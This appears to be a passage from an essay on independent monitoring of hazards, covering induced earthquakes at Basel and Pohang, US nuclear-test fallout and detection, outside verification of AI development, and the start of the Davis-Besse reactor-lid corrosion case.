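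The operator seems to have followed its rule, and it stopped pumping before any earthquake had reached the red threshold. The largest earthquake still came five hours later. Earthquakes continued even after the pressure was released, with one of magnitude 3.1 on 6 January 2007 and two of magnitude 3.2 on 16 January and 2 February. In May the instruments were still recording about one small tremor a day.

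Earthquakes can occur after pumping stops because the pressure already in the rock keeps spreading until it evens out. It spreads by diffusion, so covering twice the distance takes roughly four times as long, and the pressure may reach a strained fault weeks after the operator turns off the pump. A sensible red threshold therefore has to be well below the size of earthquake that people want to avoid, to leave a margin for earthquakes that may still come, and Basel's margin was too small.

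Residents made some 2,700 damage claims, which cost an estimated 7 to 9 million Swiss francs. The risk assessment, which came afterwards, predicted small earthquakes a few times a year over the project's thirty-year life and led to the project's cancellation in December 2009.

### Five injections at Pohang

The experimental plant was on the outskirts of Pohang, a port city of about 500,000 people. Pohang Geothermal Power, a subsidiary of NexGeo, led the project. It drilled two wells, PX-1 and PX-2, to a little over four kilometres. Between February 2016 and September 2017 it pumped about 12,800 cubic metres of water into them in five stimulations, alternating between the wells.

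In November 2015, before the first of these, the crew lost drilling mud into the rock while drilling PX-2, and small earthquakes accompanied the loss. Westaway (2021), in *Extrapolation of populations of small earthquakes to predict consequences*, interprets them as a sign that the mud had entered a fault close to slipping, the same fault that caused the disaster two years later. Nobody reported the earthquakes at the time. The project's own seismometers were not yet running, and researchers found the earthquakes only later, in archived recordings from a permanent Korea Meteorological Administration (KMA) station about ten kilometres away. As in Groningen, a public body held the data for some time before anyone examined it.

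KMA then measured larger earthquakes. Two of magnitude 2.2 occurred in December 2016, when the operator was stimulating PX-1, and one of magnitude 3.1 occurred near PX-2 on 15 April 2017, during the third stimulation.

In August 2024, Korean prosecutors indicted five people, partly over the handling of the April earthquake, according to asiae.co.kr's *Prosecutors Indict 5 People Related to ‘Pohang Earthquake Trigger’*. They allege that the accused concluded internally that the pumping had caused the earthquake, but reported it to ministries and other agencies as an unavoidable natural one. If the prosecutors are right, the monitoring worked, but the accused did not tell officials that the earthquake was human-made, the one fact that gave them a reason to intervene.

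Pumping resumed in PX-1 in August, and in September the operator returned to PX-2, the well beside the April earthquake. The prosecutors allege that it injected 1,722 tonnes of water in this last stimulation when it had planned only 320.

On 15 November 2017, about two months after the last injection, an earthquake of magnitude 5.4 or 5.5 struck Pohang. One person died. The government's white paper on the disaster, *2017 포항지진 백서*, counts 135 casualties, about 30,000 damaged structures and 1,797 displaced people. It puts the damage at 85 billion won, roughly 80 million US dollars at the time. That was about six times the damage from a stronger earthquake a year earlier at Gyeongju, to the south, because the Pohang earthquake was shallow and hit the middle of a city. Westaway estimates the full economic consequences at about 300 million dollars.

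The Korean government commissioned Korean and foreign scientists, working under the Geological Society of Korea, to investigate the 2017 Pohang earthquake. In March 2019, the team concluded that the geothermal plant had triggered it (Bahk, 2019, *2017 Pohang earthquake triggered by geothermal plant*).

### Who set the thresholds and took the readings

The Pohang project wrote its own stop rule, a "traffic light" scheme. For the August 2017 stimulation, the scheme required some action at magnitudes 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0. Hofmann and colleagues, who took part in the project through the European research programme DESTRESS, published the scheme. Westaway, of the University of Glasgow, calculated the magnitudes for it at the site. The prosecutors hold the project's leaders responsible for setting up the traffic light inadequately and for failing to follow it.

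By the time this version came into use, KMA had already measured four earthquakes near the wells at or above magnitude 2.0, the scheme's highest threshold.

The project had also struggled to measure magnitudes. Its software produced no magnitudes of the intended kind for the first three stimulations because someone had confused the instruments' raw counts with volts, and the program rejected the recordings as implausible. The team used improvised formulas instead. In early 2017 it planned to base the traffic light on one that Kim Kwang-Il and colleagues had developed from an equation for quarry blasts.

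Westaway's figures suggest that an alarm meant for magnitude 2.0 might not have gone off until about magnitude 3.9. For a magnitude 2.0 earthquake, Kim and colleagues expected the ground at a station near the site to move at 20 millimetres a second, while Hofmann and colleagues expected 0.1, a difference of 200 times. In the August data, the ground speed at that station rose about 17 times with each whole step in magnitude, so a factor of 200 is nearly two steps. The team corrected the software in August 2017, four months after the April earthquake, and could then calculate a magnitude within about twenty minutes.

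### Different magnitudes for the same earthquake

On 13 August 2017 the traffic light worked as intended. An earthquake at 04:58 Universal Time triggered an amber response. Another at 21:42 triggered a red one, and the operator stopped injecting and let water flow back out. Other scientists, including the Korean commission and a group led by Cornelius Langenbruch, a colleague of Ellsworth's at Stanford, later calculated very different magnitudes for both earthquakes.

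| Who calculated the magnitude | Scale | 04:58 | 21:42 | Highest threshold reached at 21:42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project, on the day | Moment | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Hofmann and colleagues, afterwards | Moment | 1.20 | 1.93 | 1.7 |
| Korean commission | Moment | – | 1.21 | 1.0 |
| Langenbruch and colleagues | Local | −0.43 | 0.67 | None |

Moment magnitude measures the size of the slip on the fault, and local magnitude measures the strength of the recorded shaking. Westaway argues that the two should roughly agree if both are correctly calibrated. If the project was right, it obeyed its rule, but if the commission was right, the operator stopped sooner than it had to, because the rule required only its mildest action.

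The low magnitudes count heavily against the operator, even though they seem to favour it. Scientists estimated the chance of a large earthquake at Pohang from the small ones, as the Dutch regulator had at Groningen. The formula is *N* = 10^(*a* − *bM*), where *N* is the number of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or more, *a* reflects how active the area is, and *b* is how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. The Groningen estimate, in which earthquakes become ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, corresponds to a *b* of 1. One analysis of the commission's data gave a *b* of 0.61 for the stimulations of PX-1, or about four times rarer with each step. Hofmann and colleagues' magnitudes for August give 1.12, or about thirteen times.

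Magnitude 5.5 is three and a half steps above magnitude 2. With a *b* of 0.61, about one in 140 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more would reach 5.5, compared with about one in 8,300 with a *b* of 1.12. The commission's magnitudes make the operator look over-careful on 13 August but reckless over the project as a whole, because it carried on when a disaster was a real possibility. On Westaway's magnitudes, the operator appears to have followed its rules and been unlucky.

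Westaway has good technical arguments. Hofmann and colleagues used a chain of seventeen sensors in a well about three kilometres from the earthquakes. The later studies relied heavily on the KMA station ten kilometres away, which records only 100 samples a second and so misses part of the signal from very small earthquakes. Westaway adds that a *b* of about 0.6 would be unprecedented for a geothermal project. But so was the Pohang earthquake, so the odd value may not be an error. Westaway also has a stake in the answer, because the August decisions relied on magnitudes he produced. The April earthquake was a bad sign regardless of what the smallest earthquakes showed, and the published catalogues largely agree about earthquakes above magnitude 2.

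A magnitude threshold means little until people have also agreed on which instruments to use and how to calculate magnitude. Korea had two national seismic networks with different formulas for magnitude, and no agreed standard for earthquakes this small. Britain ran into a similar difficulty after setting a threshold of magnitude 0.5 for earthquakes caused by fracking, when the national formula turned out to overestimate the magnitude of small earthquakes that only nearby stations had recorded.

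### Small thresholds and a large earthquake

Even perfect readings might not have prevented the Pohang earthquake. Ellsworth says authorities and drillers tend to focus on preventing small earthquakes that people can feel, and pay less attention to the much less likely one that could do serious harm. A traffic light system can limit complaints, but it doesn't measure how bad the worst earthquake could be. It also applies to only one injection at a time. The red light in August ended that stimulation, but the operator was pumping into the other well the following month.

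Many operators also took reassurance from a supposed link between the volume of water they inject and the largest earthquake it can cause. In 2014 Art McGarr, of the US Geological Survey, derived a limit on the total *seismic moment*, a measure of the size of the slips on the faults. The limit is 2*G*Δ*V*, where *G* is the stiffness of the rock and Δ*V* the net volume of water injected. At Pohang about 6,000 cubic metres stayed underground after the operator had let the rest flow back. With a typical stiffness of 30 gigapascals, the limit is about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ newton metres, equivalent to a single earthquake of magnitude 3.7. The seismic moment of the November earthquake was some 400 times that limit.

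McGarr and Majer (2023) reply in *The 2017 Pohang, South Korea, Mw 5.4 main shock* that the formula never applied to such a case. They adopt a distinction between induced and triggered earthquakes from Ellsworth and his co-authors. An *induced* earthquake, the only kind the formula covers, stays within the rock that the injection has disturbed, so its size depends on the volume of that rock. A *triggered* earthquake starts there but continues along the fault, releasing strain that natural forces have built up.

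This keeps the formula valid but removes most of its value as a safety limit. An operator can't tell beforehand which kind of earthquake it will get, particularly if, as at Pohang, it doesn't know that its well crosses a fault. The size of a triggered earthquake depends on the fault, so pumping less water doesn't necessarily make it smaller. Scientists have suggested that the injections changed the stress on the fault, or that the injected water dissolved minerals in it. Westaway points out that neither process requires any connection between the number of small earthquakes during pumping and the large one afterwards.

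Ellsworth would rather have civil authorities estimate the damage that earthquakes of various sizes might do, put a probability on each size, and decide whether to accept the risk. They would repeat the assessment during the project, and could stop the project if a fault became active. He thinks the signs of this at Pohang were clear enough. Small earthquakes continued for weeks after the operator stopped pumping or reduced the pressure, and they kept getting bigger. His proposal would at least give the decision to someone other than the operator and take the risk of a large earthquake into account. But it needs a credible probability for a large earthquake, and at Pohang the two values of *b* give probabilities that differ by a factor of about sixty.

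### The argument that the earthquake was natural

Ellsworth says there is "no doubt" that the project was responsible. McGarr and Majer are the main dissenters among the scientists discussed here. Their article passed peer review, but they acknowledge that nearly all the published studies attribute the earthquake to the injections, and list thirteen that do.

They conclude from its size that the earthquake was not induced, in the narrow sense, but they can't decide whether it was triggered or natural. Their main evidence is the earthquake at Gyeongju in September 2016, which was natural, had the same moment magnitude of 5.4, and occurred about 40 kilometres to the south on the same fault system. They argue that a region that had produced one such earthquake naturally could produce another. In their view, Gyeongju was the most useful warning Pohang had, and the right response was to prepare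 the city for an earthquake of at least that size. They also credit the operator with taking precautions by alternating between wells, letting water flow back out, and injecting an average of only about 10 cubic metres a day, against some 2,000 in many other projects. That average covers about 600 days, including the long gaps between stimulations, so it is a poor measure of the pressure while the pumps were running.

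The comparison with Gyeongju shows that a natural earthquake was possible at Pohang, which few people dispute, but it is much weaker evidence that this one was natural. McGarr and Majer themselves say that the similarities fit a triggered earthquake equally well. One difference suggests that the plant played a part. The fault at Gyeongju slipped around 15 kilometres down, while the one at Pohang slipped between about 2 and 6 kilometres, a range that includes the bottom of the wells. McGarr and Majer attribute the shallower slip to hotter rock beneath Pohang. They say less about the Pohang fault itself, which ran through one of the wells and had produced small earthquakes during the injections.

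Their disagreement with the majority is therefore narrower than it looks. Ellsworth and his colleagues call the earthquake "triggered" in the title of their own paper, while others, including Westaway, use "induced" for any earthquake the project set off. Hong, Lee and colleagues, in *Major influencing factors for the nucleation*, take a middle position, that earlier earthquakes and the injected water both contributed. McGarr and Majer think the difference between triggered and natural earthquakes may matter little, since natural strain did the damage either way and the injections could have changed only the timing. That is a fair point about the safety of a city on an active fault, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the operator, because an earthquake that the project brought forward by decades would still have killed someone in 2017.

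The courts have not settled who should pay. In June 2025 residents protested against an appeal court's compensation ruling they considered biased towards the government, according to asiae.co.kr's *Pohang Earthquake Public Forum "The Day"... United Call for a Just Verdict*. The case then went to the Supreme Court. asiae.co.kr's *Experts from Academia and Legal Circles Gather* describes an event that November, eight years after the earthquake, where lawyers were still debating the case's prospects.

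## Nuclear testing: measurement by the tester and by its rivals

In Groningen and Pohang, public instruments recorded the warning signs, but nobody examined the data in time. Foreign governments watched nuclear tests more closely. They wanted to know about every explosion and found ways to measure it from thousands of miles away, with or without the tester's consent. People downwind had no such instruments. In the United States, they relied on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to measure the *fallout*, the radioactive particles that drift down after an explosion. The AEC was also the federal agency that developed the country's nuclear weapons and tested them with the armed forces.

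The AEC earned no money from a bigger bomb, but it was still a hazard owner because it gained a military advantage over the Soviet Union. The US government valued that advantage above almost anything else at the time.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, a joint military and civilian task force set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, Bravo, was the first in the Castle series. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons) and remains the largest explosion the United States has produced. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the predicted yield at five to six megatons, and Los Alamos's *66 years ago* puts it at six to seven. Within hours, fallout reached inhabited atolls nearby, and the task force had to evacuate them. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, estimate that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. Fallout also landed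 on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

Kunkle and Ristvet reject the two usual explanations, the unexpected size of the explosion and a sudden change in the wind. They worked for Los Alamos, which designed the device, and for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They rely mainly on the task force's own records, which it kept partly to protect the government from legal claims. Their history therefore calls for some caution, but what it reveals about the size of the explosion reflects badly on the task force.

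On 18 February, less than two weeks before the test, the designers had told the task force that the device might yield as much as 15 megatons. They did not expect this yield but thought safety planning should allow for it. The task force's policy was to protect people against the largest possible yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, assumed a still larger explosion when he decided how far away to keep aircraft, which may have saved lives.

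These precautions did not keep fallout off inhabited islands. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached them even at the predicted yield, because cloud size does not depend strongly on yield. Union, a seven-megaton test in the same series, produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes. Every Castle test at Bikini left measurable contamination on Rongelap, one of the evacuated atolls.

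The task force made the fallout worse by exploding Bravo over a shallow coral reef, which filled the cloud with heavy particles that fell quickly. It had developed a way of testing on barges in deeper water, partly to reduce local fallout, but Bravo had more instruments than any other test in the series. The scientists needed solid ground for the pipes, nearly a mile long, that led from the device to their recording equipment. Dropping the device from an aircraft would have greatly reduced the fallout, but the planners rejected that too, because they would have lost most of their measurements and no available bomber could carry the device safely. Measurement thus added to the hazard, as it did again in 2026, when AI tests reached real systems.

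The fallout measured after an earlier test had also been misleading. In November 1952 the task force's predecessor exploded Mike, a 10.4-megaton device, after evacuating the nearest inhabited atoll. Monitors from the AEC's Health and Safety Laboratory found puzzlingly little fallout, and most of the debris seemed to have dispersed high in the atmosphere. When planners prepared for Bravo sixteen months later, Mike was their only example of an American explosion on that scale.

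### The wind and the boundary

On 31 March Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told the press that the wind had shifted and carried the fallout over the islands. The task force's leaders disagreed and cabled AEC headquarters that the forecast had been nearly right. At the heights that mattered, the wind had differed from the forecast by about ten degrees, well within the normal error, though in an unlucky direction. Air Force weather officers complained that Strauss had damaged their reputation. Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that he may have relied on an early report of a narrow strip of heavy fallout, which only a shift in the wind could have explained. He may therefore have been mistaken rather than dishonest, but his explanation still blamed the weather for a failure of planning.

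Before each test, the task force tried to keep people out of the fallout by drawing a sector 30 degrees wide and 500 miles long, based on the forecast winds, and searching it for ships and aircraft. It did not allow the sector to include an inhabited island. This rule gave little protection to an island just outside the sector if the forecast could easily be wrong by ten degrees.

A much better-known boundary, the official Danger Area around the test site, was meant to stop foreign ships and aircraft from learning how powerful the bombs were. Many people later assumed that it marked the limit of harmful fallout. An early version would have separated the people of Rongelap from the neighbouring atoll where they fished and gathered breadfruit, and strict enforcement might have meant moving them. The US Navy concluded that the islanders posed no threat to security, so officials redrew the line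 and let them stay, without considering whether fallout might reach them.

### Why the builders were wrong

The prediction was still wrong by a factor of two or more. Bravo's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits a nucleus of lithium-6, the rarer kind of lithium, the reaction produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses with the deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. About 40 per cent of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. For decades, most people thought the prediction was wrong because the designers had failed to realise that fast neutrons would also make tritium from the lithium-7.

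The explanation seemed plausible because physicists knew little about that reaction. On the day of the test, a journal published one of the first estimates of how readily lithium-7 makes tritium. By July, after Bravo prompted them to look harder, scientists at Los Alamos had raised the estimate more than sixfold, close to the modern value. The explanation appeared in popular histories and Los Alamos's internal documents.

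Bates and Chadwick (2024), who work at Los Alamos, call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They report that modern calculations show lithium-7 contributing little to the explosion. Colleagues at Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, got similar results with their own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations misjudged how the materials behaved under extreme conditions, but little documentation survives, and they think the full reason may never be known.

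The new account is probably better than the old one, since two laboratories checked it with different programs. But outside physicists cannot repeat the calculations, because the programs and the design of the device are secret. The public therefore has to take the correction largely on trust, as it did the builder's original explanation of its own mistake for seventy years.

### A warning for photographic film

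After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, Kodak noticed spots on some of its film. The company traced them to the cardboard packaging, and J. H. Webb, one of its scientists, concluded that a nuclear explosion somewhere in the United States had contaminated the cardboard. ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)* identifies the source as fallout from Trinity, the first nuclear explosion, a secret test in New Mexico that July.

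When the AEC began testing in Nevada in January 1951, a snowstorm brought fallout down far from the test site, and radiation there reached 25 times its normal level. Imaging Resource's *Not-so-secret atomic tests* (2013) quotes a reassurance from the time that there was "no possibility of harm to humans or animals". It adds that the AEC treated Kodak similarly until the company threatened to sue. The AEC then promised Kodak advance notice of tests and forecasts of where the fallout would land. According to Deseret News' *Film manufacturers told of 50s fallout while public was not*, the arrangement covered the whole photographic industry, but not milk producers or consumers.

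Milk mattered because it carried iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine produced in nuclear explosions. The iodine fell on pasture, cows ate the grass, and people drank the milk. The thyroid gland collects iodine, so it received a concentrated dose of radiation, particularly in small children, who drink a lot of milk and have small thyroids. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so farmers who knew fallout was coming could have fed their cows hay for a few weeks, and families could have switched to powdered milk.

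The AEC could therefore forecast fallout and deliver a warning, and it did both to protect film. Kodak was better placed than a family with a small child because it could see the contamination in its own film without needing anyone's permission, and its lawyers could make it expensive to ignore the complaint.

In *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products* (1963), Harold Knapp of the AEC's own fallout studies branch examined the link between fallout on the ground and iodine-131 in fresh milk. By then, most of the above-ground explosions in Nevada had taken place, in the 1950s.

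In 1983 Congress instructed the government to estimate the radiation doses Americans had received from fallout. The National Cancer Institute took until 1997 to publish its results, and had to reconstruct the doses largely from measurements the AEC's monitoring network had made during the tests. It estimated that the average American alive at the time had received about two rads to the thyroid, and that young children had received several times more. That August it said the fallout had probably caused between 10,000 and 75,000 additional cases of thyroid cancer. The range is wide because such a reconstruction involves a lot of guesswork, and doctors still cannot tell which patients' cancers were caused by the tests.

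The U.S. Senate's *Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950-60* (1997) records a hearing on the findings in October 1997. Before the hearing, the Las Vegas Sun's *Study's slow release may mean more thyroid cases* reported that Senator Tom Harkin intended to ask why publication had taken so long. The AEC no longer existed by then, so the tester's wish to continue testing can't explain the delay. By 1997, publication could only help people seek a diagnosis, because it was too late for them to avoid the milk.

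### The Utah sheep

In 1953 an unusual number of sheep died after grazing near the Nevada test site. Their owners sued the government, and in 1956 Judge Christensen, sitting without a jury, ruled that the tests had not killed the sheep. The government's experts had blamed exceptionally cold weather during lambing and shearing, along with malnutrition, poor grazing and common diseases.

Part of the evidence came from Hanford, an AEC site in Washington State, where scientists had fed radioactive iodine to sheep. The ewes developed thyroid problems, and their lambs were weak and died young. The Utah lambs had also died young, but the Utah ewes had normal thyroids. A report comparing the two groups concluded that the Utah sheep showed no sign of the damage found in the experiments. It did not describe what had happened to the Hanford lambs, though its references led to papers that did.

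The case revived after congressional hearings in 1979. A House subcommittee concluded that the AEC had "knowingly disregarded and suppressed evidence" linking the deaths to fallout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests*. The sheep owners returned to court in 1981, with Knapp, the former fallout researcher, as their main witness. The same judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah decided in *Bulloch v. United States* (1982) that the government had committed fraud on his court.

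Christensen found that government lawyers had held back the information about the lambs, and that officials had pressed vets to change or play down their opinions. He also objected to some carefully worded answers, such as the government's reply when the owners asked whether anyone in the investigation disagreed with its report. It said it knew of nobody who "now" disagreed, but one of the vets, Dr Veenstra, later testified that he had never abandoned his view that radiation might have contributed. Christensen wrote that the AEC and its associates had a "virtual monopoly of knowledge". The Dutch inquiry into Groningen used almost the same phrase four decades later.

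In *Bulloch v. United States* (1985), the Tenth Circuit appeals court overturned Judge Christensen's ruling by five votes to two. The majority held that before the first trial the owners had the relevant data, the vets' successive reports and access to the experts. The owners had also produced their own radiation maps, and Hanford's results had been public since 1953. The majority concluded that the owners had chosen how to present their case, lost, and waited 25 years to complain. The two dissenting judges replied that Christensen had heard both trials and was better able to judge who was telling the truth. They thought it mattered less whether the owners could have found the information than whether the government had tried to make it harder to find.

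No finding of fraud therefore stands, and neither court established beyond doubt what killed the sheep. The majority had some strong evidence. The deaths began before the test called Harry, which the owners partly blamed, and the dogs and horses with the flocks seemed unharmed. But the two sides were not equal even if, as the majority argued, everyone had the same data. The AEC had conducted the investigation and the experiments, and the owners could mostly only choose among the results. By 1981 two of the vets were dead and no physical evidence remained, so nobody could repeat the measurements.

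### Rainier and the 250 miles

Fallout was also a nuisance to the testers. Gerald Johnson, who ran Livermore's test programme, recalled waiting up to three weeks in 1956 for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. On 19 September 1957 the laboratory exploded a small 1.7-kiloton bomb, called Rainier, some 900 feet underground, and for the first time all the radioactive material stayed there.

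Burying a nuclear test made it safer for people nearby and harder for anyone else to observe. The physicists Harold Brown and Hans Bethe warned early on that burial might also be "the most effective method of concealing" a test. A buried test would produce no fallout and no useful sound, so a distant observer could detect only the shaking of the ground. To prove that the explosion was nuclear, someone would have to find the radioactive remains underground and take a sample.

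How far the shaking travelled was now a political question, because governments were unlikely to agree to ban tests they could not detect. The AEC, which wanted to continue testing, publicly announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 250 miles away. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Rainier event* explains that the AEC had announced the test in advance so that seismic stations could try to record it. Some distant stations had succeeded, including an American one in Alaska, 2,300 miles away, according to the Reno News & Review (2019). The journalist I. F. Stone had noticed a discrepancy in the first newspaper reports. After scientists protested, the AEC corrected its figure to 2,300 miles.

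The critics' figure overstated how easily anyone could have recognised the test, although the AEC's first figure had understated how far away it could be detected. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) examined the Alaskan recording and found numerous signals of similar strength within the same 24 hours. About ten earthquakes a day around the world produce waves comparable to Rainier's. A scientist who knew when the bomb had gone off could identify its signal, but one who did not would have had to match recordings from several stations to show that they came from the same event.

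Critics could test the AEC's claim against other people's instruments, which the Utah sheep owners mostly could not do. The evidence improved quickly. Time reported that Gnome, a five-kiloton test in New Mexico in December 1961, was recorded in Sweden, in Finland and near Tokyo, 6,000 miles away. All the recordings showed the first outward push that helps distinguish a bomb from an earthquake.

### Detection from the air and in children's teeth

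By then the United States had been watching Soviet tests for more than a decade. Strauss had pressed for a system to detect foreign explosions when he was a member of the AEC, before he became its chairman. In early September 1949 an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. The products of a nuclear explosion decay at different known rates, so chemists separated the dust into its elements and used the remaining proportions to estimate the date of the explosion. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb on 29 August without announcing it. President Truman made the test public on 23 September.

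The United States detected the Soviet bomb without Soviet permission or data, so the detection was fully independent. As a warning, it had mixed results. Kunkle and Ristvet describe how the news revived American interest in a test site at home and helped persuade Truman to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. The detection thus contributed to the development of Bravo. Shevlane and colleagues feared that news of a competitor's results would similarly make an AI company hurry.

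Citizens could also take measurements. Strontium-90, another product of nuclear explosions, behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to milk and then into children's bones and teeth. In late 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis, Missouri, began asking parents for their children's milk teeth, and they eventually collected around 300,000. They recorded when each child was born and how the child had been fed, grouped the teeth, and measured the strontium-90 in them. The early results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels had risen in children born as testing increased.

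The AEC could neither prevent this study nor control its results, because parents owned the teeth and a university laboratory could measure them. But children shed milk teeth years after the teeth form, so the survey recorded past exposure and came too late to protect the children who took part. It could help only later children, by adding to public pressure for a test ban. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

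### How many stations are enough?

The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, partly because the American government thought seismologists could not monitor them well enough. Scientists from both sides had tried to settle the question at a conference in Geneva in 1958, when Rainier was still the only contained underground test they could study.

According to Richards and Zavales, the number of stations depended on the size of explosion that the negotiators wanted to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts and thought existing seismic stations would be enough for underground tests. The Americans calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would achieve the same success rate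 at five kilotons. The conference recommended a system based on his proposal.

That still left between 20 and 100 suspicious events a year that instruments could not identify. The Western countries wanted inspectors to visit each site, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto. The West also would not rely on stations run by a suspected country. The main sign of an explosion was that the ground first moved upwards at every station, and a technician could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires.

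The United States then reported data from its underground tests of October 1958, which suggested that earthquakes that could be mistaken for an explosion of a given size might be ten to fifteen times more numerous than anyone had thought. The Soviet delegation had reason to be suspicious, since the tester had again supplied figures that made a ban look harder. Richards and Zavales conclude that, by the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the Americans had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. By then the opportunity for a ban had passed, and in the three decades after the early talks failed, the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Britain, China and India carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

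A rival also has an interest in the result. Seismic waves travel more efficiently through the rock beneath the main Soviet test site than through the rock beneath Nevada, so a Soviet bomb looked larger on distant instruments than an American bomb of the same power. Studies within the US Defense Department demonstrated this effect in the early 1970s, but the government refused to accept it until 1977 and then used a correction that was too small. The Reagan administration later relied on the inflated estimates when it accused the Soviet Union of breaking a limit of 150 kilotons. As when the AEC understated how far its own test could be detected, scientists elsewhere could identify the error because they had recordings and understood how the waves travelled.

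The modern monitoring network largely does not depend on either the tester or a single rival. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world. Seismometers detect underground explosions, underwater microphones monitor the oceans, and other sensors pick up low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. Member states receive the data and draw their own conclusions.

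The treaty has never come into force, because several countries that must ratify it have not done so, but most of the stations already operate. They recorded all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. The first was smaller than a kiloton, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with it. The United States has accused Russia and China of secret tests too small for the network to identify reliably. Both governments deny the accusations.

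### Why outsiders succeeded

Distant observers could measure nuclear tests because some sign of the explosion always left the site. An explosion in the air spread dust across borders, and a buried one shook the ground. Testers could weaken the signal by burying the bomb deeper or using a smaller one, but they could not test a large bomb without producing a signal.

The observers also wanted to find what the tester wanted to hide. The United States paid for aircraft and seismometers because a Soviet bomb threatened it. Parents in St. Louis wanted the truth for a different reason. Nobody with that much money and technical skill had a similar interest in Rongelap or the Utah sheep until long after the harm was done. A government that observes its rival's tests very well may still observe its own poorly.

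Finally, all sides knew the same physics. American chemists could interpret dust from Soviet explosions because they had studied dust from American ones. Without that knowledge, the filters would have shown only that the air was more radioactive than usual. Seismologists in Sweden and Japan could use the same equations as seismologists in Nevada if they allowed for differences in the rock.

### What outsiders can see of AI

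A rival government could measure signals from some parts of AI development without permission. Companies train frontier models in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips that need cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Satellites can photograph these sites and measure their heat, while power lines and chip purchases give further clues. An observer could combine these into a rough estimate of how much computing power a company has.

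It is much harder to discover what the company is doing with its chips, because the same chips can train a new model, run an old one for customers or perform unrelated scientific calculations. As with the Rainier test, an observer may detect activity without being able to identify it. Even an observer who knew that training was under way could not calculate what the finished model would be able to do, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, and a model can have abilities that its makers discover months later, as happened with GPT-3.

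An AI model is a file, and one that could help someone make a weapon gives off no heat or radiation to distinguish it from a harmless one of the same size. AI also has no equivalent of the equations used to estimate a bomb's power from seismic waves, so outsiders generally have to use a model to find out what it can do. Once a company sells access, anyone who can pay may test the model within the company's terms and safeguards. Like the tooth survey, such testing is fairly independent but comes after exposure has begun.

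Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore go beyond satellites to include inspections of data centres and chips that record how they are used. These might show that a company or country had kept below an agreed amount of computing. They would also revive the 1958 arguments about who operates the instruments, how many inspections to allow and whether the inspected party can refuse. An AI developer that controlled the recording equipment might be able to tamper with it, as Western scientists at Geneva feared could happen with the wires. Even a perfect count of computing would measure danger only indirectly, and it would become less useful as smaller models grew more capable.

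AI companies also have different interests from the AEC, which was part of a state that sought security. The AEC hid the power of its bombs, could classify the evidence, and had the armed forces to keep strangers away. An AI company seeks revenue, so it has good reason to advertise what its models can do. Customers, courts and regulators may also be able to extract information that the AEC could withhold. But the company has less reason to publicise an ability that would delay a release. Rival companies have the expertise to expose such an ability and would gain from a competitor's embarrassment, but they sell similar products, and any resulting rule would probably apply to them as well.

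## Davis-Besse: a reactor inspection delayed to suit the operator

In late 2001 FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, persuaded its regulator to let it delay an inspection by seven weeks. When the reactor was shut down, workers found a hole in its lid. Instruments thousands of miles away can record a nuclear test, but nobody outside a power station can detect hidden corrosion in its steel, and even the staff may have to shut down the reactor to look for it. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its operator has a financial interest in when the inspection happens.

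Unlike the Dutch regulator at Groningen, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had legal power to stop the hazard, and it had its own inspectors at the plant.

### How acid ate through the lid

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor, in which water at about 600°F (315°C), kept liquid by high pressure, carries heat away from the nuclear fuel. The water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the nuclear reaction. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the reactor's lid, or *vessel head*, as an 80-ton steel cap about six inches thick. Tubes called *nozzles* pass through the lid and guide the control rods, which can stop the reaction.

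Boric acid corrodes carbon steel, so a thin lining of stainless steel protects the inside of the head, but the outside is unlined. The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that can crack after years under stress in hot water. When water escapes through a crack, it usually turns to steam and leaves harmless dry crystals behind, but some of it can stay liquid beneath the crystals. As this liquid slowly evaporates, the acid becomes more concentrated and attacks the steel. A 1987 industry study concluded that the acid could eat away up to four inches of steel a year.

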